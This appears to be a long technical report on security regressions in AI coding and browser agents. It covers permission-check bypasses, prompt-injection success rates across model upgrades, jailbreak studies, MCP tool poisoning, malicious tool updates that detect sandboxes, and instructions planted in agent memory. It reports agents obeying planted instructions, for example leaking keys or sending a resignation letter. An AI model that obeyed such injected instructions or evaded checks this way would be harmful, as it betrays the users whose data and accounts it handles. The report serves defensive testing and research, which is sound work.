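The publication dates for CVE-2026-40068 and CVE-2026-47751, taken from GitLab's *CVE-2026-40068* (2026) and OSV's *GHSA-8q5r-mmjf-575q* (2026), are a poor guide to when the flaws were open. Anthropic fixed CVE-2026-40068 in version 2.1.84, which must have been released by 4 April because the later version 2.1.90 was available by then. The advisory appeared at least 20 days after that fix. Version numbers and release dates are therefore a better basis for measuring how long a protection lasted.

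The table leaves out three flaws from Phoenix Security's *Claude Code leak to vulnerability* because they don't concern the permission rules. These flaws let attackers slip extra commands into a command line. Phoenix Security found all three and attributes them to a single root cause.

### Meged's criticism of bug bounties

Anthropic paid Meged a bounty in each round. He thinks paying was right and says the company treated him well, but he objects that bounties encourage vendors to treat every report as isolated. A bounty covers one specific bug, so a vendor can pay generously many times without looking at what the reports have in common. If the same researcher keeps getting through the same part of the design, each payment suggests that the vendor considers the problem closed while the underlying exposure remains.

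He told Help Net Security that Anthropic's fixes "weren't inadequate or lazy" and that each one closed the hole he had reported. The attacks became harder to detect with every round, so the patches made an attacker's work more difficult.

The public record partly fits Meged's description. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, reports that Anthropic issued several patches before it assigned a CVE number, and the CVE entry covers only the approval of Hugging Face. Someone reading the advisory would not learn that two related attacks had come before it. But this doesn't establish that bounties were the reason. Anthropic's engineers may have connected the reports and still chosen to fix the urgent hole first. Meged also builds automated attack-testing agents at Novee, so he has a commercial interest in arguing that vendors' own checks aren't enough.

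The accounts by Help Net Security, Witts and Underhill include no reply from Anthropic to this criticism. Witts reports only that the company has since added security capabilities to Claude Code.

Anthropic could keep the payments and still address the problem by recording which boundary the attack in each report crossed. A second report about the same boundary would then prompt a design review as well as a patch. The regression tests could be grouped the same way, so that a developer who changes one of these checks sees every reported attack that has got past it.

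### Gemini CLI and Codex CLI

Meged found the same general weakness in Google's and OpenAI's coding agents. In each, one part of the agent harness classified something as safe, and a later part relied on that classification when it no longer held.

When Gemini CLI ran a command, it didn't enforce a restriction that the operator had configured. Meged had used the security settings that Google's documentation recommends for untrusted input. Google gave the flaw 10.0, the highest score on the standard severity scale, and changed the trust model for every automated run. Underhill calls this a breaking change, meaning some existing setups would stop working until their owners adjusted them. Meged prefers Google's response because Google titled its advisory "Update to the Trust Model", which acknowledges a problem with the design.

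The Codex flaw depended on two stages of work that shared a folder. During the first stage, an attacker could get instructions written into AGENTS.md, a file that tells Codex how to behave in a project. The second stage had more privileges and loaded the file as trusted. OpenAI separated the stages in its own project and documented the file as untrusted input. Witts says that all the vulnerabilities have been patched, but Underhill reports that the researchers warned other organisations with similar shared stages may still be exposed. OpenAI can't fix those setups by changing its own project.

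### Checking trust where an output is used

An agent harness typically attaches a label such as "read-only" or "pre-approved" early on, and later components rely on it without checking that it still applies. Meged proposes that the harness should check trust again "at the point of consumption, not just at the point of decision".

In a Claude Code Action job, for example, a command that reads a file may correctly count as "read-only" because it changes nothing. Another part of the job then posts the command's output in a public discussion. Each step follows its own rules, but together they publish a secret. Under Meged's proposal, the part that posts the comment would separately decide whether to post it, based on where the text came from and who could see it. In Codex, the privileged stage would likewise check who had written AGENTS.md before following its instructions.

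This requires the agent harness to track where each piece of data came from, even after the model has summarised or rewritten it. That is hard to do reliably, and a cautious system would interrupt users more often. The Hugging Face route is harder still to catch, because a pattern of visits leaked the secret, which never appeared in text that a later check could inspect. It is safer to keep secrets out of any job that reads strangers' text. Underhill recommends giving these agents fewer permissions and isolating the stages of their work, which would limit the damage even if a trust check failed.

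Meged says the flaws he found were in the agent harness and that prompt injection was "just the delivery mechanism". A regression test can therefore replace the model with a short program, as in the ChatGPT case. The program puts a marked fake secret or an untrusted instruction into one stage, and the test checks whether a later stage publishes or obeys it. Meged advises teams to trace every path from the agent's output to a component that uses it with different privileges. Each path needs a test, and anyone who adds a path should have to add its test in the same change.

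## Model upgrades that weaken resistance to attack

The flaws in Claude Code's permission checks were in program code, which developers can compare line by line between versions. A returning vulnerability is harder to spot when the only change is a new model that follows planted instructions the old one usually ignored.

The best evidence comes from system cards, the documents in which AI companies report their safety tests of a new model. Anthropic reports its prompt injection results by surface, meaning the kind of work that exposes an agent to untrusted content. It also tests earlier models against the same attacks, so a single card can show whether an upgrade improved or weakened resistance to them.

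### From Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 and Opus 5

In May 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8 was easier to hijack than Opus 4.7 in coding, computer use and tool use, but harder to hijack in a browser. Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 showed large improvements over Opus 4.8 in every setting. The table gives attack success rates with extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons in writing before it acts.

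| Surface and measure | Safeguards | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, share of attempts | None | 2.34% | 7.03% | 0.56% |
| Coding, share of attempts | Probes | 0.43% | 2.09% | 0.18% |
| Computer use, share of attempts | None | 0.46% | 7.14% | 0.54% |
| Computer use, share of attempts | Probes | 0.61% | 5.11% | 0.25% |
| Browser, share of attempts | None | 40.0% | 31.5% | 3.70% |
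| Browser, share of attempts | Standard in May 2026 | 4.2% | 0.5% | – |
| Browser, share of attempts | Auto mode | – | 0.08% | 0% |
| Tool use, at least one success in 100 attempts | None | 6.0% | 9.6% | – |
| Mixed tasks, at least one success in 15 attempts | None | – | 5.5% | 2.0% |

The attacker in coding and computer use (where the agent operates a screen) was Shade, a program from the security company Gray Swan that refines its attacks over many attempts. Probes are small detectors that check the model's internal activity for signs of an injection. Auto mode combines probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions.

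Shade's success rate in the computer-use test rose about fifteenfold from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8. The test had only 14 scenarios, but with 200 attempts at each, Shade succeeded at least once in seven of them against Opus 4.8, compared with one against Opus 4.7. In the coding test, the number of scenarios in which Shade eventually succeeded barely changed, from 24 of 40 against Opus 4.7 to 23 against Opus 4.8, but a typical attempt was three times as likely to work against Opus 4.8.

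A one-week Gray Swan contest with human attackers ranked the models in the same order, with Opus 4.8 between Opus 4.7 and the older, weaker Sonnet 4.6. The contest had 12 scenarios in tool use, coding and browsing, and Gray Swan did not tell contestants which model they were attacking.

Anthropic calls the coding result with safeguards a "slight regression", although 2.09% is almost five times 0.43%. It considers Opus 4.8 a better compromise because the model interrupts legitimate work less often by mistaking harmless content for an attack. That may suit many customers, but they can't judge because Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate alongside its attack results. Anthropic also says that safeguards bring the system "in line with Opus 4.7". This is true for coding only if Opus 4.7 has no safeguards, and it isn't true for computer use whether Opus 4.7 has safeguards or not.

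VentureBeat, a technology news site, led its report with the 31.5% browser rate and credited Anthropic with disclosing a regression. Both statements are accurate, but the regression was in coding. In the browser, Opus 4.8 did better than Opus 4.7. Some of that improvement may come from the choice of attacks, because professional testers developed them against Opus 4.7, and attacks selected for working on one model tend to make the next one look safer.

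### Zero successes in the browser

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, and that this result applies only with auto mode on. The fair comparison is therefore with Opus 4.8 in auto mode, which failed once in 1,290 attempts. A difference between one failure and none is very weak evidence about which model is better. A clean result in 129 scenarios also doesn't rule out a weakness in similar ones. If 2% of such scenarios were open to attack, a sample of this size would still miss them all about 7% of the time.

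The rates without safeguards are more informative. VentureBeat points out that companies that build their own agents on Anthropic's API, the interface through which programs call the model, don't get the safeguards included in Anthropic's products. For them, Opus 5's attack success rate in browser use, 3.70%, was much lower than Opus 4.8's but higher than the 0.93% of Sonnet 5, an earlier and generally less capable model. A company that moved its browser agent from Sonnet 5 to Opus 5 for better performance would have roughly quadrupled the attack success rate. In computer use, the same move would have cut the rate from 2.25% to 0.54%.

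The two cards together show an even larger reversal. Without safeguards, the browser rate was 5.9% for Claude Mythos Preview in the Opus 4.8 card and 29.7% for Mythos 5 in the Opus 5 card. Anthropic doesn't compare the two models directly, but the test was probably the same, because both cards give the same figures for Opus 4.8 and describe 129 environments. With auto mode, no attack succeeded against Mythos 5 either. An API customer without those safeguards would have had to find the weakness by testing.

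### When the test changes with the model

Comparing attack success rates from successive system cards can suggest a regression that never happened. According to VentureBeat, no attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded in coding, even after 200 attempts per attack. For Opus 4.8, the success rate was 7.03%. Between the two tests, however, Gray Swan had trained a stronger version of Shade because the original could no longer find any successful attacks against Anthropic's latest models. Anthropic warns readers not to compare the new results with those in earlier cards.

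The other surfaces have similar breaks:

- Browser: when Anthropic released Opus 4.5, it used an automated attacker that combined known techniques. Anthropic reported 8.0% for the model alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards. The jump from 8.0% to Opus 4.7's 40.0% reflects more complex web environments and stronger attacks, and gives no sign of whether the model itself got worse.
- Tool use: The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Opus 4.5 a 63% rate after 100 attempts on a Gray Swan benchmark. Opus 4.7's 6.0% is much lower, but Anthropic has since stopped reporting attacks in which the user is the attacker, so the two results may not cover the same attacks. With Sonnet 5 it retired the benchmark altogether, because its models scored too well for the results to separate them.
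- Computer use: Anthropic used the same attacker for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, so the rise between them is a fair comparison. VentureBeat gives Opus 4.6 a rate of 17.8% on one attempt. If that test was also comparable, resistance improved greatly with Opus 4.7 and then lost part of the gain.

Harder tests are necessary because a test that every model passes can't detect a decline. Anthropic reruns older models whenever it changes the test, which makes the decline from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 visible. A developer who replaces the attacks in a regression suite should also run the outgoing model on the new attacks before retiring that model.

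### OpenAI's connector score

OpenAI's figures cover only one attack surface, connectors. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI's score for resisting known attacks fell from 0.998 for GPT-5.4-thinking to 0.963 for GPT-5.5, and that the company didn't describe this as a regression. If the score is the share of attacks resisted, the share that succeeded rose about eighteenfold, from 0.2% to 3.7%.

Despite their limits, known attacks are good for finding regressions. A static attack set doesn't change between models, so a lower score means the new model follows instructions the old one resisted. The drop would be unmistakable if OpenAI ran 1,000 attacks, but it could come from one or two unlucky results if OpenAI ran only 50.

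Promptfoo, a company that makes tools for testing AI systems, reported a comparable fall between two older OpenAI models, from 94% with GPT-4o to 71% with GPT-4.1. The figures are Promptfoo's own, and it had a commercial reason to publish them. They illustrate the problem but don't show how current models perform.

Variants of a single release can differ more in their resistance to attack than successive releases do. On the mixed-task benchmark in Anthropic's Opus 5 card, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 20.8% of cases against GPT-5.5 and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of its successor. Against the other two versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna, they succeeded in 30.4% and 43.9% of cases. A customer who switched from GPT-5.5 to the newer Luna would have more than doubled the attack success rate. Anthropic published these figures about a competitor's models, though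 Gray Swan built the benchmark with two government institutes and several AI developers.

### Jailbreaks of Fable 5 and Fable 5.1

A newer model can also be easier to jailbreak than its predecessor. Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I), tested three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests. It measured harmful answers, not agent hijacking, and a model's resistance to one could improve while its resistance to the other gets worse.

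In each test, an uncensored open-weight model acted as the attacker, rewriting the harmful request to get past the target's refusals. The attacker used two methods on all three targets. In tree search, it tried several versions of the request, kept the promising ones and refined them using the target's replies. In persuasion, it rewrote the request once, for example as a question from a researcher, and got no feedback. Five models from different companies then judged the answers that an automatic scorer had flagged, and an attack counted as successful only if at least four of them rated the answer harmful.

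| Result on the matched attacks | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both methods together (15,652 attempts per model) | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Share of attempts that got any answer | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Tree search, answered attempts only | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Persuasion, answered attempts only | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

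Fable 5.1 gave harmful answers three times as often as its predecessor, Fable 5. The main flaw in this comparison is that Franco attacked Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 with one Qwen model, then attacked Fable 5.1 with a newer Qwen model some months later. The higher rate could therefore come from a weaker target, a better attacker, or both.

Franco argues that a better attacker can't easily explain the pattern. A better attacker should have raised the success rates of both methods by a similar amount, but the rate for persuasion rose far more than the rate for tree search. It also shouldn't have made Fable 5.1 look safer anywhere, yet the success rate of tree search on child-safety requests fell from 10.17% to 5.49%.

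The second argument is fairly good, but the first is weaker than it looks. Persuasion depends heavily on how well the attacker writes because it gets only one chance, while tree search gives a clumsy attacker several chances to recover. A newer attacker model that wrote more convincingly could therefore have raised the persuasion rate most. Franco considers the direction of the change defensible but its exact size uncertain, and says that rerunning Fable 5 with the newer attacker would settle the question. Until someone does that, the study is suggestive evidence of a regression.

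The judging rule also affects how the models rank. Fable 5 had the lowest rate under every rule, but Fable 5.1 was worse than Opus 4.8 when at least three judges had to agree and slightly better when one or two were enough.

### Are newer or more capable models safer?

Two larger studies compare many models, and neither supports the assumption that upgrading a model improves its resistance. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models command-line tasks and planted malicious instructions in the files, web content and program output that the models would encounter. GPT-5 followed the malicious instructions in 26.3% of runs, compared with 16.8% for the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo and 8.4% for GPT-5-Nano, a smaller model. The rate for the later GPT-5.4 was 12.6%.

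Google's Flash-Lite line got worse, from 17.6% with Gemini 2.5 to 41.9% with a preview of Gemini 3.1. A separate automatic check for concrete damage, such as stolen files, found a similar rise, from 15.3% to 36.2%. The two models had different numbers of runs, so a different mix of attacks may explain some of the gap.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition with $40,000 in prizes, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. The organisers hid the models' names. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and, in nearly every scenario, keep the user from noticing. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

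More capable models resisted attacks slightly better in the competition, but with so few models the correlation (−0.31) could easily be chance. Nguyen and colleagues found a similarly weak correlation (−0.28). Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its general ability. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored about the same on a difficult science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi.

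There is better evidence that resistance improves over longer periods. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks from the competition, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. In Anthropic's browser test without safeguards, the attack success rate fell from 50.7% for Sonnet 4.6 to 0.93% for Sonnet 5.

Testing with old attacks exaggerates this trend. The replayed set included attacks that people had developed against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but none developed against Gemini 3 Pro. Anthropic likewise optimised its coding attacks on earlier models before using them on Opus 5, and when it published the Opus 5 card, it was still preparing a contest for people to attack that model directly. Outdated attacks can't fully explain the trend, though, because the browser attacks still worked on Mythos 5 nearly 30% of the time. The long-term trend is probably real, but developers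 can't rely on the next upgrade following it.

### Why resistance can fall

Training a model to follow instructions more closely can also make it more likely to obey an attacker. Nguyen and colleagues read GPT-5's runs and found that it often treated planted instructions as a legitimate part of the job. It carried them out along with the user's task, which it completed in 94.3% of the attacked runs, so checking only task completion would not have revealed the problem. This side effect isn't inevitable, since GPT-5.4 followed the attacker less than half as often and still completed 87.8% of its tasks.

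Companies also change how readily their models refuse. Users dislike needless refusals, but a model that answers more requests has more opportunities to answer a harmful one. Fable 5 gave no answer to almost half of the jailbreak attempts. When Franco counted only the answered attempts, most of Fable 5's advantage over Fable 5.1 against tree search disappeared, but its advantage against persuasion remained. The models must therefore differ in something besides their refusal rates, or the attackers must have differed.

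An upgrade can make a model refuse more harmful requests in one setting and fewer in another. Opus 4.8 refused 95.08% of malicious requests in Claude Code, up from 91.15% for Opus 4.7, but it refused only 81.70% of harmful tasks on a computer screen, down from 89.29%. Anthropic says the model was more willing to start such tasks without considering what they were for.

Safety training can also improve resistance in one area but not another. Anthropic trains its models to resist injections in simulated web pages, which might help explain why Opus 4.8 improved in the browser while it got worse elsewhere. Fable 5.1 did better than Fable 5 on child safety, but 45.6% of attempts on psychological manipulation succeeded against it. These explanations are plausible, but the cause of any particular regression remains unestablished because none of the tests varied only the training.

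An old safeguard sometimes works poorly with a new model. Nguyen and colleagues tested a safeguard that rewords untrusted text before the agent reads it. The rewording reduced the attack success rate by an average of 16.3 percentage points across five models, but raised the rate slightly for two of them. A developer who had tested this safeguard on one model could therefore switch to another and find that the safeguard made attacks more likely to succeed.

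A model upgrade can also weaken resistance to attack if the company has removed a safeguard that its earlier models no longer needed. Whenever the model read a file, Claude Code used to add a reminder to consider whether the contents were malicious. Anthropic removed the reminder after finding that it no longer gave any model a measurable benefit. Removing it was reasonable, but a later model could need it again. Anthropic would find out only if it kept testing new models both with and without the reminder.

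### Silent updates and pinned versions

The models in these comparisons all have different names, so a developer at least knows that something has changed. In a silent update, the model changes but its name stays the same. Providers commonly offer both a general model name, which they can redirect to a newer version, and a dated name, which stays with one version. Using the dated name is called pinning.

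Pinning the model version lets the developer decide when to upgrade. The developer can run the old and new models against the same attacks on the same day, compare the results for each attack surface separately, and postpone the upgrade if resistance has fallen. If a problem appears after the switch, the old version is still available for comparison. Without pinning, the developer may discover the change only when a scheduled test fails, and by then the old model may no longer be available to test.

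However, a pinned model is only one part of the service:

- Safeguards can change around it. When Anthropic improved the safeguards in its browser extension, attack success against Sonnet 4 fell from 10.7% to 2.0% without a new model. A less successful change to the safeguards could raise the rate just as quietly.
- Another model may answer. Anthropic describes safety classifiers that cause Opus 5 to fall back to Opus 4.8, which is much easier to hijack. A test suite that never triggers those classifiers says nothing about the fallback.
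- Settings matter as much as versions. Turning off extended thinking raised Opus 4.8's attack success rate in coding from 7.03% to 17.44%, but lowered it in the browser from 31.5% to 17.8%.
- The agent harness matters too. Nguyen and colleagues took attacks that had worked in their simple test harness and repeated them in Claude Code and Codex CLI with the same models. Only 102 of 456 worked again. Some would probably have failed on a second try in the original harness as well.

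Pinning is also temporary, because providers eventually retire old versions, sometimes before customers have finished with them. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, was withdrawn before Nguyen and colleagues could measure how well it worked without attacks. A developer who waits for the retirement notice may have to accept the replacement's weaknesses or fix them in a hurry.

An unchanged model also becomes less safe as attackers improve. The original version of Shade found no successful attacks on Anthropic's latest coding models, but the retrained version found some against the same models. Staying on an old version can also mean missing an improvement. A company that had pinned Opus 4.7 for a computer-use agent would have been right to skip Opus 4.8, but by July it would have had good reason to test Opus 5, which was as resistant as Opus 4.7 in computer use and far more resistant in the browser.

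## Tools that change after an agent has passed its tests

An agent's tools can change even while its model is pinned, often because an outside supplier publishes an update. The agent may then fail a security test that it used to pass, or keep passing while the updated tool does harm that the test doesn't detect.

### How an agent comes to trust a tool

Many agents reach outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections. A program called an MCP server offers the tools. When a session starts, the agent harness requests a list of tools from the server, which returns each tool's name, a plain-language description and a schema of the inputs it accepts. The model reads this information to decide which tool to call.

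The user typically approves a new tool once, and the approval carries over to later sessions. Suppose the developers of the email assistant connect a calendar tool, rerun their test with the 200 planted emails and again record an attack success rate of 2%. A month later, the calendar's supplier releases an update. The model, system prompt and agent harness haven't changed, but the developers measured the 2% with the old version of the tool.

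### When the description changes

Because the model reads tool descriptions as text, an attacker can hide instructions in them. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025) named this tool poisoning. That month the company also showed that an attacker could wait until the user had approved a tool before changing its description. According to PolicyLayer, a security vendor, the demonstration used a server with a harmless tool that supplied a fact of the day. The second time the server started, it sent a new description that told the agent to forward the user's WhatsApp messages through a separate, legitimate server. Invariant Labs tested this in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and attacked no real users.

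Willison (2025) called the problem of changing tool definitions "a huge issue". It was still unsolved a year later, when *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, reported that the programs connecting to MCP servers don't alert users when a tool's definition changes.

Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, measured what happens once a poisoned description reaches the model. They tested eleven frameworks (code libraries for building agents) and, as a twelfth configuration, OpenAI's API without a framework. Each agent had an ordinary task, one legitimate server and one malicious server, and access to a folder containing a planted secret. The 12 configurations, 18 models and 45 attack scenarios made 9,720 combinations. They counted an attack as successful if the agent issued a call that served the attacker, such as one aimed at the attacker's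 address, or if a request reached that address.

Attacks succeeded in 22.9% of the runs that produced a verdict. Only 255 of the 2,113 successful attacks delivered the secret, partly because many of the malicious tools were dummies that recorded a call but sent nothing.

Nine of the twelve configurations had success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. One of the nine was the bare API, at 25.3%, so the other eight frameworks offered practically no protection of their own. The three exceptions had accidental causes:

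- AG2 (4.6%) rarely completed the outgoing call, even when the model asked for it.
- Pydantic AI (16.6%) refused to load two tools with the same name, which blocked the 14 scenarios that imitated a legitimate tool.
- smolagents (34.4%) presented tools to the model as program code, which seems to have made the hidden instructions more persuasive.

The models differed far more, from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro. Shaikh and Montaruli conclude that, apart from those accidents, all the resistance they observed came from the model. Developers who rely on that resistance may lose it when they next upgrade the model. The scenarios came from published attacks, so similar ones may have been in some models' training data.

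The framework has some effect that the averages don't show. For Llama 4 Maverick, the success rate varied by 36.5 percentage points across the nine similar configurations. A developer therefore has to test the exact combination of model and framework that customers will use.

### A description scanner and the vendors' answers

Shaikh and Montaruli found no framework that checked tool descriptions for hidden instructions or compared them with earlier versions. To see how much such a check would help, they built a simple scanner that looked for phrases that read like commands, encoded text and descriptions over 500 characters.

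The scanner rejected 20 of the 45 scenarios. It also flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions (7.2%), six of them because they referred the model to a related tool. All the correct detections came from the check for commands, and the other two checks produced only false alarms. In the 25 scenarios the scanner missed, the instructions were outside the description or in a form it didn't detect, such as a company policy or a foreign language. A developer could use this scanner as a lightweight first filter, but most of the scenarios would still reach the model.

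The researchers sent five reports to four organisations, which rejected all five as not being vulnerabilities for them to fix. The maintainers of the MCP software kit answered that the application running the agent should review tool calls. LangChain said its library should pass on descriptions unchanged and was "not the appropriate place for any sort of validation". Microsoft said an attacker would already have to control the server, and that the documentation for its AutoGen framework describes servers as trusted. deepset, which makes Haystack, also called this trusted configuration but agreed to clarify its documentation.

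The vendors have a point, because installing a malicious package is dangerous in any software. But a user who trusts a server when installing it hasn't examined later versions. Unless a vendor changes its position, each agent's developer has to add the missing checks.

### When the code changes but the description doesn't

Reviewing an agent's tool calls can't expose an attack in which every call looks normal. Kan, Luo and colleagues (2026) built such an attack, ETUDE, in *Beyond Prompt Injection*. A harmless tool first passes a security review. An update then adds a malicious operation to the tool's code but leaves its name, description, schema and normal results unchanged. The operation runs when the agent calls the tool, so the model never receives a malicious instruction that it could refuse.

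All seven agents tested (Gemini CLI, Codex CLI, Claude Code, DeepSeek Harness, OpenCode, Pi and Goose) ran a tool's updated code under the approval that the user had given to the old version. The main test used a text-tidying tool whose update also tried to send out a file of fake credentials, place an order through a test service, or overwrite a research note.

The attack worked in all but two of 2,100 tasks, and the user received the correct text in 99.6% of them. The average attack success rate across these tests and others with different models was 97.6%, and the lowest rate for any combination was 80%. The researchers wrote the tools themselves, so the study shows what a malicious supplier could do but doesn't estimate how often it happens. There is a precedent in ordinary software, where a maintainer of XZ Utils, a widely used compression program, spent about two years earning trust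 before adding a backdoor.

For comparison, Kan and colleagues put malicious instructions in the updated description, which worked only 20.2% of the time. With the same model, Claude Code made the extra tool call in 297 of 300 tasks, while OpenCode never made it.

The researchers had added the initial security review to the experiment themselves. The review stopped the malicious code every time they submitted it before first use. They then tried several checks on the update itself, including some on code they had obfuscated (scrambled so that it still runs but is hard to read).

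| Check on the update | Malicious updates | Harmless updates |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the approved file, set to stop all three attacks | Blocked 3 of 3 | Blocked 22 of 40 |
| Review by a language model, readable code | Rejected 98.3% | Rejected 0 of 100 |
| Review by a language model, obfuscated code | Rejected 6.7% | Rejected 7 of 100, 2 unclear |
| SkillFortify scanner, readable code | Rejected 3 of 3 | Rejected 20 of 20 |
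| SkillFortify scanner, obfuscated code | Rejected 0 of 3 | Rejected 0 of 20 |
| SkillSpector scanner, readable code | Rejected 0 of 3 | Rejected 0 of 20 |
| SkillSpector scanner, obfuscated code | Rejected 3 of 3 | Rejected 20 of 20 |
| Trial run in a sandbox | Flagged 30 of 30 | Flagged 0 of 30 |
| Trial run of a version that detects the sandbox | Flagged 0 of 10 | – |

Neither scanner separated malicious updates from harmless ones. Each gave both the same verdict and reacted only to whether the code was readable.

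The trial run did best because it recorded the tool's file and network activity. A test that checks only the conversation or the finished task would miss ETUDE. But one version of the tool detected the trial run's sandbox and did nothing harmful there, then carried out the attack in every ordinary run. A regression test for tool updates therefore needs to monitor files and network traffic in an environment as close as possible to the one customers use.

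### Instructions that stay in memory

An agent's memory also changes through use after testing. In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) studied the text files where coding agents keep project rules and the user's preferences between sessions. They planted malicious instructions in a fictional user's files, then gave Claude Code and Codex ordinary work. Some trials had three sessions, with tasks that the planted instruction could affect in the first and third and an unrelated task in the second.

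In ten trials, Claude Opus 4.7 never obeyed an instruction planted in a file to add code that exposed the user's private login key, but the instruction was still there at the end of every trial. In ten other trials, the planted instruction was to recommend a particular credit card. Opus never followed it, but removed it in only one trial. In one example from the study, Opus told the user that the text looked like a prompt injection and offered to delete it.

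Leaving the decision to the user is defensible, but a later session may run on a weaker model. Gadgil and colleagues warn that users close to a usage limit may switch to one, though they didn't test such a switch. Claude Haiku 4.5 exposed the key in 60% of first sessions and 100% of final ones. The researchers think it became less suspicious when it found its own earlier code in the project. These percentages are rough estimates because they come from only ten trials, and in a separate batch of single sessions, Haiku exposed the key 80% of the time.

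An agent can also make a malicious instruction persist by saving it to a file. GPT-5.2 failed to detect that a request to install a library version with known flaws was malicious, and copied the request into AGENTS.md, which Codex loads automatically in every session.

The study assumes the instruction is already in the file. In early attempts, the researchers couldn't easily use outside content to make an agent write such an instruction there, but a user could import one by copying someone else's configuration. Radware had also shown that a shared file could add instructions to ChatGPT's memory.

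A harm can therefore return through the agent's memory after a successful fix. Blocking the emails that planted an instruction doesn't remove the copies already in users' saved memories, so developers need to search for those copies when they release the fix. The regression test should start with the instruction in memory and run several sessions, including some with the weakest model that users can select. It should record separately whether the agent obeyed the instruction and whether the instruction was still in memory at the end.

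Gadgil and colleagues recommend explicit review before an agent changes its most influential files. They also suggest letting less trusted notes supply facts but not override safety rules. Agents are given memory so that they can learn from their work, and both measures would make that harder.

### Countermeasures and their limits

Developers can pin a tool to an exact version, as they can a model, but then they miss security fixes until somebody reviews the new releases. Even a pinned tool can change. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pinned 16 public MCP servers and sent the same requests to their 59 tools eleven times over eleven weeks. Seven tools began to answer differently. Three were weather tools that returned new content, and a fourth, which recommends Amazon documentation, drifted from its original answers. The other three changed after a reinstall because their developers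 hadn't pinned a supporting library. None of these changes looked malicious, but an attacker could change a pinned tool in the same ways.

Hashing helps to detect such changes, because a file's hash, a short fingerprint of its contents, changes when the file does. Comparing hashes of tool descriptions at the start of each session would have caught the WhatsApp demonstration with almost no effort, but it can't catch ETUDE, because the description stays the same. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) proposes also hashing each tool's code and the libraries it depends on. That works for tools on the developers' own machines, but not for a service whose code they can't see. A changed hash also shows only that something has changed, and most changes are harmless.

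Someone then has to decide whether to accept the new version. Kan and colleagues argue that approval should apply to the exact code that someone examined, so that any change cancels it. This would close the gap that ETUDE exploits, but the new approval is only as good as the examination behind it. Users who see a prompt for every minor update will probably stop reading the prompts. Digital signatures prove who published an update, but a malicious maintainer can sign a harmful one.

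Developers can also rerun their tests when a tool is updated. A change to the tool's description is a reason to rerun the prompt injection tests, because the model now reads different text. If the code has changed, testers can use a short program to call the tool directly and record its effects. Chen and colleagues tested another method, which stores a tool's answers to many requests when the tool is approved and compares them with its later answers. In 16 agent tasks with tampered tools, this method reduced the number of tasks that received wrong data from 15 to 9. The remaining errors came from two tools whose stored requests never triggered the altered behaviour. The method would also miss ETUDE, because ETUDE returns the right answers.

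The remaining option is to limit what a tool can do when it runs. A tool that tidies text needs no network access and no files beyond the text it receives. If the operating system enforces those limits, the ETUDE update can't send the credentials, place the order or change the note, even if nobody noticed the update. Kan and colleagues recommend such limits but didn't measure how well they work. The limits help less with a tool that needs broad access. An email tool must be able to read private messages and send new ones, so a malicious update could leak mail without exceeding its permissions.

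## ChatGPT Atlas: retraining a browser agent on newly found attacks

Limiting tools gives little protection to an agent that needs broad access, such as one working in a browser where the user is logged in to email and a bank. Its security then depends largely on whether the model ignores planted instructions. Developers can make that more likely through adversarial training, in which they collect attacks that work against the model and train it to continue the user's task when it encounters them. In December 2025, OpenAI described such a programme for ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser it had launched two months earlier with an agent that could read pages, click and type on the user's behalf.

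### From a new attack to a new model

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a cycle that the company intends to keep repeating:

1. OpenAI trained a language model to write prompt injections. It used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts so that it makes more like them.
2. While planning an attack, this attacker model could send a draft to a simulator. The simulator worked out how the browser agent would respond and returned a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker revised the draft and tried again, several times over.
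3. The attacker found a new class of attacks. OpenAI says it also saw strategies that neither its human testers nor outside reports had turned up.
4. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent's model against the attacker, giving priority to attacks that the current version failed to resist.
5. OpenAI also strengthened the safeguards around the model. Records of successful attacks can reveal gaps in the monitoring or in the safety instructions that the model receives.
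6. OpenAI shipped the new model to all Atlas users.

In OpenAI's published example, the automated attacker left an email in the user's inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and resigned on the user's behalf. OpenAI says most earlier automated attackers could trigger only simple failures, such as one unwanted tool call, whereas this one could steer an agent through tens or hundreds of steps. It also had an advantage over criminals because it could see the agent's full reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't show to outsiders.

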